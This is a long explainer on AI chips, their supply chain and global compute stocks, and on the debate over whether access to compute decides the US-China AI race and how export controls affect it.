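# Do chips and computing power set the pace of national AI development, and what does that mean for the AI race?

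## How AI depends on chips, and which countries make them

Advanced AI models run on specialised processors, and only a few companies in a few countries can make the most advanced ones. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about whether access to these chips decides which countries lead in AI, and by how much. They also disagree about how a lead in chips affects the race between rival developers. It might give the leader room to be careful, or it might make everyone hurry.

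The dispute is mostly about the United States and China. American companies design and own most of the world's AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the leading ones, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Much of the argument therefore depends on how companies make these chips and who controls them once they leave the factory.

### What an AI chip does

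A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Both require an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another's results. A processor that does thousands of them at once therefore finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time.

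Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) descend from chips for drawing computer graphics, which requires arithmetic similar to AI's, and they can still do a range of other work. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialised. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes them as circuits customised for the operations that AI models use most.

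AI computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. A chip's speed is how many it can do per second (FLOP/s). People in the field use "compute" loosely for either the operations that went into a model or the stock of chips available to do them. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about two quadrillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Developers have already gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, so little speed is left to gain this way.

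Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each type of chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips (*AI Chip Owners*). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a data centre with 100,000 of each has about 330,000 H100e.

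This compares specifications on paper, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data from its memory or a neighbouring chip. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a second index that also takes in memory and communication between chips. It found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary compute had grown 2.6 times. Two countries with the same number of H100e could therefore differ a good deal in what they can run.

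### From design to data centre

To make a chip, engineers first decide what it should do, simulate it, and use specialised software to turn the result into a blueprint of the physical circuit. IAPS estimates that this design stage takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, at companies with tens of thousands of employees. Nvidia leads by a wide margin. By late 2025, according to Epoch AI, its chips made up about half of all AI chips sold and more than 66% of the computing capacity in use. Even so, design is the step most open to competitors, which include Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China. Newcomers may have more trouble with software, because programmers have spent years building on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools. Epoch AI judges Huawei's counterpart far less mature, which leaves Huawei's chips further below their rated speed in practice than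 Nvidia's.

A chip design is also tied to a factory. Nvidia and most of its rivals own no chip plants and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The designer fits each chip to the foundry's rules for a particular manufacturing process, so a designer that loses its foundry has to rework the chip as well as find another plant.

The foundry starts with a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across, called a wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it in ultraviolet light. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and the foundry etches away the material under the gaps. It repeats the cycle with new patterns and materials, through hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries trillions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Finer patterns let a designer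 fit more transistors on each chip, so the chip can do more arithmetic.

The finest chip patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The machines are hard to copy largely because an imitator also has to reproduce the suppliers' skills. Based on ASML's own decades of development, Low, Turner and Dean argue that forecasts of Chinese EUV machines at commercial scale should start from the late 2030s, and forecasts for the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), from the mid-2030s.

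A month after that forecast, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines. This is probably consistent with the forecast, because China makes five machines a year to ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*), and its EUV prototype had yet to make a chip.

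To run a foundry, a company needs both the right machines and a high yield, which is the share of chips that come out free of defects. If a process has 500 steps and each one goes right 99.9% of the time, only about 61% of the chips will survive all of them. At 99% per step, fewer than 1% will. Real defects do not follow so simple a rule, but the calculation shows why experience on the factory floor matters so much. High yields are especially hard to achieve for AI chips because they are so big, and a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect.

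Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has more of that experience than anyone. It makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has no EUV machines. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

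Even TSMC cannot expand quickly. A new plant takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, mostly because of the clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. CNAS found that TSMC and the big memory makers also spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they had overbuilt after the pandemic and feared doing it again. The supply of AI chips in 2026 therefore reflected what a few cautious firms had invested years before. TSMC has since begun production at its first plant in Arizona, part of a planned $165 billion investment there. Customers have already booked all the output of its fourth Arizona plant, though construction had not started by May 2026.

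An AI chip's arithmetic units, which are on a piece of silicon called the logic die, sit idle unless data reaches them fast enough. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers right beside the logic die. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The memory business had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated cycles of shortage and glut bankrupted most of the others. That history discourages the survivors from adding capacity too fast and would deter most private newcomers. China's CXMT has started to make HBM, though Epoch AI places Chinese HBM two generations behind.

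High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets less public attention than lithography, but it accounts for most of what American designers spend on chip components. Epoch AI estimates that its share rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the logic die's share stayed at about 13 or 14%.

A packaging plant then joins the logic and memory chips. Both sit on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon containing thousands of tiny wires, because ordinary connections could not carry enough data between them. The dominant packaging method is TSMC's CoWoS, so the supply chain depends on the company at a second step.

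Different steps in chipmaking run short at different times. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Makers of phones and computers used most of the remaining logic, so Nvidia could get more by outbidding them, but it had few other buyers to outbid for HBM and packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the shortage from packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to memory later in 2025, with advanced logic likely to tighten as the next generation of chips moves to a newer process. CNAS, writing the same month, thought logic was already among the tightest constraints. The packaging shortage eased first because TSMC was able to expand capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later.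 This is discouraging for a country trying to build the whole chain at home, because the scarcest component limits the output of finished chips however well the other steps are going.

Manufacturers mount the finished chips on circuit boards, install the boards in servers and put the servers in racks. One of Nvidia's standard racks links 72 GPUs. A data centre also needs network switches, ordinary processors, storage and cooling. No single company dominates server assembly as ASML dominates advanced lithography, but assembly adds delay, and chips can sit unused for weeks or months after delivery.

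The last step is supplying electricity. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, and the equipment around it roughly doubles that. Unlike the earlier steps, electricity is not monopolised by any foreign company, but a shortage can still hold a country back. According to CNAS, electricity was the most common limit on new AI data centres in the United States in 2024 and 2025, before chips became the tighter limit in 2026.

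### How much compute the world has

The world's stock of AI chips had the computing power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. That computing power had grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. The report calls TSMC a single point of dependency because it makes virtually every leading AI chip in that stock. The data centres that house the chips had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand.

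The total is probably a little low. It comes from Epoch AI's data from early 2026, which show the stock growing by only half a million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, after nearly four million in the quarter before. Sales did not collapse that autumn, so some companies' figures were probably not yet available. By May 2026, Epoch AI's total was around 20 million. These totals are estimates based on company revenues and analysts' reports, and the uncertainty on most of the underlying sales figures spans a factor of about two.

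In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew around six times a year, as developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, more than the world had at the end of 2025.

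Chip sales are growing so fast that older chips soon become a small share of the total. If sales keep multiplying by 2.5 each year, the chips sold in the latest twelve months make up about 60% of all those ever sold (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). A country that received no new chips for a year would therefore have its share of the world's compute fall to two-fifths of what it was, even if it kept every chip it had. For the same reason, a country that starts late has missed little if it can buy freely.

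Newer chips also make computation cheaper. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022, six times the price of the company's leading chip of 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A developer limited to older chips therefore pays more for each answer its models produce.

### Making, owning, hosting and using chips

Saying that a country "has" a certain amount of compute can mean that it makes the chips, that its companies own them, that the chips are located there, or that its developers use them.

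No country makes a leading AI chip alone. A typical Nvidia chip is designed in the United States and fabricated in Taiwan on Dutch machines, with memory that is usually Korean. The countries that make the chips do not necessarily own them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

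Hosting is harder to measure. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, but such totals count a small server hall the same as a giant AI campus. They rank Germany above China, though nobody who studies AI compute believes Germany has more of it. Customs records are a better guide, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 72% covers all companies' chips in the United States. Its similarity to the 71% above is a coincidence, because that figure covers five companies' chips in any country, and American cloud companies often build abroad. Data on individual sites is less complete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

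OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent most of their hardware from cloud companies and own very little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre owned by SpaceXAI, which develops rival models. The five largest American developers together used about 6 million H100e, roughly a third of the world's stock. Much of the rest is used to run other companies' AI services or to select the advertisements and posts that people see online. A country's total stock is therefore a poor guide to how much of it is used for frontier models, the most capable of their time.

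Making, hosting and owning chips each bring a different kind of control. The government of a country that makes chips, or an essential part of them, can block future sales but has little control over chips already abroad. A host government can inspect a data centre or cut off its power. An owner can decline to renew a lease, so a developer that only rents is in a weaker position than its models might suggest. Developers can also rent chips in other countries, which is known as remote access. Epoch AI notes that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, but these companies can also rent from data centres elsewhere. A Chinese developer that does so may train a model on chips made, owned and hosted outside China.

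## The case that access to chips sets the pace

Some analysts conclude that chips decide who leads in AI because they see little else separating the United States and China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. On this view, the American lead rests on computing power alone. David Feith (2026) is slightly more cautious in his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, calling compute "likely" to be the decisive factor.

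The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Why America Wins* that "it all comes down to compute", although the group thinks the United States is probably ahead in methods too. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the American developer Anthropic, made the narrower claim that chips and the tools to make them are the most significant factor that can be controlled. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because a government can block chip shipments more easily than it can stop ideas from spreading. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from rules that hold them back, so its claims need independent support.

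Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. More compute makes AI more capable, and the compute that a frontier model needs grows several-fold every year.
2. Talent, data and better methods cannot make up for a large shortage of compute, because methods spread quickly between rivals and finding new ones takes compute too.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, and China will not be able to make enough of its own for years.
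4. Developers with more compute can do more AI research, increasingly with AI systems as the researchers, so a lead in compute tends to grow.

Therefore, the country with the most access to chips will lead in frontier AI, and export controls can decide by how much.

### From compute to capability

The best-known link between compute and capability is the scaling law for training. When developers train the same kind of model with more compute, and increase its size and data to match, its error falls along a predictable curve:

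L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and L is the model's error when it predicts text it has not seen. E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. A and α are positive constants, which researchers estimate by training models of several sizes. The avoidable error, L − E, falls as a power of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts it by the same proportion. For language models, α is small. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the avoidable error by about 11%, and cutting the remainder by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

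In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argues that the practical gains from more compute are much larger than the fall in error suggests. Amodei runs Anthropic and was among the first to document scaling laws, while he was at OpenAI. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, so the gap between two developers depends on the ratio of their compute, not the absolute difference.

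Developers have rapidly increased the computing power they use to train AI. Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, writes in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that AI training grew from using two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice the rate at which sales of new computing power are growing. To keep up, a developer has to train for longer or take a growing share of the world's chips.

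*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, bases its long-run case for export controls on the growing number of chips needed to train a frontier model. OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and Harithas cites forecasts that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. He thinks China can gather enough smuggled, modified and domestically made chips to match the largest American training runs for now, but not once those runs require millions. China also needs more chips because its own are weaker. Heim estimates that it might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and a cluster three times as large uses more energy and is harder to coordinate.

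Reinforcement learning is a further stage of training in which the developer gives a model problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. According to Amodei, when developers began to use this on a large scale in 2024, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to do it at the same time. This is how he explains R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's first. He expected richer developers to pull ahead again as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. On his account, a new training method can briefly let poorer developers catch up with richer ones, so how long a lead in chips lasts depends partly on how often such methods appear.

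Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that developers use most of their compute for experiments rather than for training the models they release. Researchers have to try many ideas and check that the promising ones still work at a larger scale. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, but they too spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. If copying published methods were enough, they could have avoided most of the spending on experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, therefore describes better algorithms as a product and a multiplier of compute rather than a substitute for it.

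Amodei also expects better methods to increase demand for chips. If a new idea halves the cost of training a model of a given quality, developers can keep the saving or spend it on a better model. He argues that they nearly always spend it, because more capable models are worth so much. He guessed in early 2025 that such ideas were cutting costs about fourfold a year, which would put DeepSeek's low training costs roughly in line with that trend. The argument works best for methods that every developer soon learns. A method that only one side knew, or that helped only developers with few chips, would change the relative positions of the two sides.

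Finally, a developer needs chips to run its models for customers, and their payments help it buy more chips. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A company with too few chips to serve its customers loses some of the income it would need to catch up.

### Why a lead might grow

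If AI systems can do AI research, a developer will need compute both to run copies of its models as researchers and to carry out their experiments. The AI Futures Project expects compute to become the scarce input, because the supply of research talent could grow enormously while the stock of chips stayed almost the same. It modelled a case in which AI increased the research workforce a thousandfold and every new worker was as good as the best human researchers. Progress became only 25 times faster, because the researchers had to wait for compute to test their ideas.

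The AI Futures Project may underestimate the value of talent when it concludes that it would barely matter if China had two to four times as much as the United States. In the group's own figures, a thousandfold increase in simulated researchers makes research 25 times as fast. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the exponent is about 0.47, and four times the talent would make research about 1.9 times as fast. The true gain is probably smaller, since the simulated researchers were also better than most human ones, but it could still be worth having. The group argues more convincingly that good Chinese research soon helps American developers too, because companies copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and read one another's papers.

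Anthropic describes a loop in which a developer with more compute runs more experiments, finds better algorithms and trains better models, which then help with the next round of experiments. In January 2025 Amodei said only that this could create a lasting advantage, but by May 2026 Anthropic wrote as though the lead in compute would create one. Epoch AI agrees that AI systems that do research could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if the ratio of their compute stayed the same, but in April 2026 it judged the gains so far to be "maybe noticeable".

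The loop may also be weaker than this suggests. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If they did this badly, running more copies would add little. The leader could use its spare chips for larger experiments instead, so it would keep some advantage, but that advantage would grow more slowly.

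### How many months a compute lead is worth

A simple calculation turns a ratio of compute into a time lag. It uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that the leader's largest training run uses R times as much compute as the follower's, that both use equally good methods, and that effective compute on both sides grows by a factor of g each year. The follower will match the leader's present model when its own effective compute has grown R-fold. Its effective compute grows by g^t in t years, so:

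g^t = R, and therefore t = ln(R) / ln(g)

A reasonable starting value for g is 12. McGuire estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. According to MIT CSAIL, researchers from Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University found that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Multiplying the two rates gives about 12.

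If g is 12, a twofold lead in compute translates to a lead of about 3 months, a sevenfold lead to about 9 months, and a 25-fold lead to about 16 months. The sevenfold lead is roughly the American share of all AI compute sold since 2022 divided by the Chinese share. The 25-fold lead is Nvidia's computing output for 2026 divided by Huawei's, under McGuire's most generous assumptions about Huawei.

More recent estimates make g larger. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying these central figures gives a g of 50. A follower needs to match an existing level of capability, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up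 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to do that falls. Its range of 16- to 60-fold a year would put g between 80 and 300.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Lag if R = 2 | Lag if R = 7 | Lag if R = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (compute 5×, software 2×) | 4 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 12 (compute about 4×, software about 3×) | 3 months | 9 months | 16 months |
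| 25 (compute 2.5×, software 10×) | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 50 (compute 5×, software 10×) | 2 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 250 (compute 5×, software 50×) | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |

While growth is this fast, even a very large lead in compute therefore puts the leader only months ahead. Each doubling of the leader's compute relative to the follower's adds about three months if g is 12 and two if it is 50, whether the leader goes from parity to twice the follower's compute or from 25 times to 50 times. Likewise, a follower that doubles its compute by smuggling or renting chips gets only two or three months closer.

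These lags are shorter than some published ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. For the same advantage, the formula gives 11 months if g is 12 and 7 months if g is 50. A tenfold advantage would equal a two-year lead only if effective compute grew about 3.2 times a year, and training compute alone has grown faster than that. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028, and cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If g is 12, that ratio gives a lead of just under a year, and a two-year lead would require a ratio of 144.

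Anthropic's higher figure depends on chips and on the assumption that the United States also limits distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The formula is accurate only if the leader and the follower have equally good methods. It understates the lag if the follower cannot learn the leader's methods, and overstates it if the follower finds better ones.

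It also assumes that each country puts the same share of its chips into its largest training run. The AI Futures Project expects the shares to differ. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of five, which would give the United States a lead of about eight months with g at 12. In its scenario, however, China gathers 10% of the world total into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The ratio between the two projects is 1.5 to 2, which would give the American company a lead of two or three months, slightly less than the three to six months by which the group expects China to trail. American compute is currently scattered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

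The ratio may not stay steady either. McGuire expects Huawei's output to fall from about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, even on assumptions generous to Huawei. If AI researchers also speed up the leader's progress more than the follower's, the lag will lengthen every year. For example, if the leader starts with seven times the follower's compute, and its effective compute grows 24-fold a year while the follower's grows 12-fold, the lag starts at about nine months and lengthens by a little over three months each year. Such a lead would take years to become overwhelming, unless the difference in growth rates kept widening.

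Growth in training compute could also slow for everyone, in which case any given compute ratio would amount to a longer lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and theirs grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their training runs could not grow much faster than the supply of chips. The table's third row shows the result if training compute grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year.

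A lag of a few months may still matter a lot. When capabilities grow faster, the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner, but the gap between them at any moment is just as large. Anthropic gives the example of its Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. When Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile government with a few months' lead could use such a model to break into systems that nobody had yet repaired. A head start of a few months is worth much less for aims that take years, such as automating factories.

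### Matching one model and matching the whole supply

Heim thinks compute matters even if China's best model is as good as America's. He expected Chinese developers to match American models during 2025, and did not think this would show that export controls had failed. (In May 2026, Anthropic said the best American models were still at least several months ahead.) American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still train one very good model if it makes that a priority.

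He compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many different products or meet all the demand for them, and each unit costs more. In the same way, a country short of chips can support fewer frontier developers, try fewer approaches at once and run its models for fewer people. It also has less computing power to offer customers abroad.

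Heim describes AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on the available compute. In a RAND commentary, he says the United States has roughly ten times China's computing capacity, and so about ten times as many potential AI workers, though the shares he gives there, 77% and 12%, imply a ratio nearer six. Either way, the advantage is proportional to the number of chips. A sevenfold lead in compute may put the leader's best model only six months ahead, but it lets the leader run about seven times as many copies of an equally efficient model, however fast models improve. A lead in total capacity is therefore much less fragile than a lead in the best model.

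Harithas takes nearly the opposite view. He argues in the CSIS paper that what matters is whether China can gather enough compute in one place for at least one developer to match the American frontier, not how much each country has in total. The two disagree mainly about what the countries are competing for. Harithas writes about a race to artificial general intelligence, in which strategists believe whoever gets there first will dominate for generations, so a single project could settle it. Heim is thinking of AI's effect on a whole economy. He told TIME that the United States clearly leads on most measures, but that we don't have the numbers for the best ones.

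People who believe compute is decisive disagree about which country gains from delay. Harithas thinks delay helps the United States, because he expects training runs to outgrow any collection of chips China can assemble. He allows that China might find methods that need far less compute or learn to train models across scattered data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks delay helps China, because China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if the United States and its allies restricted chipmaking equipment more strictly. Its forecast of an American lead depends on AI taking over most AI research in 2027 or 2028, and it accepts that China would be in a strong position if that happened in the 2030s instead.

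## The case that other things matter more

People doubt that chips decide the AI race for several reasons. Some think better methods let a country manage with fewer chips. Others think that refusing to sell chips to China helps Chinese chipmakers, that countries gain more from using AI widely than from building the best model, or that something other than chips will run short first.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, drew on all of these ideas in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People can hold these ideas and still want to limit what is sold to China. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) agrees with Huang on several points but wants the United States to keep its controls on cutting-edge chips.

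### Better methods can take the place of chips

A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips can match the rival if its methods are ten times as efficient. Huang told Patel that chips now improve by about 25% a year, while good computer science can still bring tenfold gains. He said that "most of the advances in AI came out of algorithm advances", and he considers China's large number of AI researchers its fundamental advantage.

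Scarcity may also push engineers towards better methods. Chan says that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese developers than at American ones, largely out of necessity. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into parts and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek has also designed models that compare each piece of text with only a selection of the preceding text, instead of all of it. Other developers store each of a model's numbers in as few as four bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate.

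*Beyond Chips* (2026), from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, takes DeepSeek's success as a sign that adaptation can counteract a shortage of compute. It compares today's export controls to those of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Those controls delayed adversaries' access to technology but did not prevent it.

Chinese developers are less sure that methods are enough. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave his company's new model, M4, only 50 marks out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power. His team had redesigned the whole system in response and, by his account, made it 55 times as efficient as two months earlier. That gain would more than cancel out a tenfold shortage of chips if it applied to training as well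 as to running the model, and if rivals did not improve. Yan's low mark suggests that at least one of these conditions does not hold. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang, the founder of DeepSeek, said in July 2026 that China trails the United States by 6 to 18 months, mainly because it lacks compute rather than talent.

The small gap between Chinese and American models is also weaker evidence for this argument than it looks. Chan thinks it probably comes from a mixture of efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. Smuggling and renting are ways of getting access to chips, and distillation depends on someone else having already trained a better model. But he also thinks Chinese developers have made real innovations, which American researchers recognise.

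The AI Futures Project expects that those innovations may soon help American developers too. Chinese developers often publish their models with detailed technical reports, while Chan says American companies now share less of their latest research.

Huang argued that China does not need to match American compute because it already has enough to build models as capable as those that worry Washington. Patel replied that no such threshold exists, and that any extra compute lets a developer train a better model or run more copies of it. This disagreement matters more than Huang's figures, which are loose. He told Patel that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, but Epoch AI estimates that it has about seven times as much as China.

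If better methods can replace chips, the best Chinese models should keep pace with the best American ones even as the gap in compute grows. The argument would be much weaker if the Chinese models fell steadily further behind while their developers kept finding good new methods.

### Blocking sales builds up Chinese chipmakers

Huang's main public argument is that export controls protect Huawei from competition. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. He said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (Arab News, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’*, 2025). He later put Nvidia's share at zero (TechRadar, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*). Chan cites an estimate from the market research firm IDC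 that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, so foreign chips probably still had the larger share over the whole year.

On this account, the harm to the United States comes in stages. Chinese customers fund Huawei's next chips. Chinese programmers, who Huang says make up half of the world's AI developers, learn Huawei's tools instead of Nvidia's CUDA. They then release open models that run best on Huawei chips, and customers in other countries buy those chips to run them. In remarks to two House committees, quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Huang compared this to the loss of American leadership in 5G mobile networks.

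Patel questioned whether selling chips to China would keep its programmers loyal, since Chinese companies built strong electric car and smartphone industries even though Tesla and Apple sold excellent products there. Huang replied that a driver can switch car brands in a day, whereas moving software to a different kind of chip takes a lot of work. He has a point, but the work is not prohibitive, since Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, as Patel noted.

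Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that American technology companies became dominant by competing in open markets, and that cutting Chinese companies off from the best chips only helps their government reach the self-sufficiency it wants. He compares the controls to American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, which the government abandoned after businesses and civil society protested. The comparison is imperfect because almost nobody can copy an ASML chipmaking machine the way anyone can copy encryption software.

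In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after the US imposed export controls on their Chinese customers. The suppliers' bank lending, profits and employment also fell. These findings support Huang's claim that controls hurt American companies, but they don't show whether Chinese chipmakers became stronger as a result.

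Chinese industry figures expect the controls to help domestic chips. Liang told investors that domestic chips had a historic opportunity to replace Nvidia's, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). In November 2026, after Nvidia stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that a long halt would speed up the switch to domestic chips, according to Tao Mingyang's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Chinese officials talk less about opportunity, and that month the commerce ministry condemned new American limits on remote access as interference in normal trade.

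Huang's argument is weakest on whether China would buy American chips if it could. Chan says China announced in 2014, well before the controls, that it aimed to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030, though he thinks American restrictions greatly accelerated the effort. The US government licensed some H200 sales in 2026, but Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the chips its licences covered. If the Chinese government would keep Nvidia out anyway, Huawei would be protected even without American export controls.

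More customers also help Huawei only if it can make more chips. Chan says China's main near-term bottleneck is its capacity to manufacture advanced chips, because Chinese foundries cannot buy EUV machines. In a protected market, a chipmaker that already sells everything it can produce gets higher prices and perhaps more investment, but it cannot quickly fill the extra orders. The United States restricts sales of both chips and chipmaking equipment, so the two kinds of control may partly offset each other. Huang's prediction would be wrong if Chinese chipmakers had plenty of customers for years and still could not increase production much.

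### Wide use matters more than the best model

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve over a long period and come to be used in most industries. An economy can take decades to reorganise itself around one of them. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most from it, even if another country leads in the new industries that attract the most attention.

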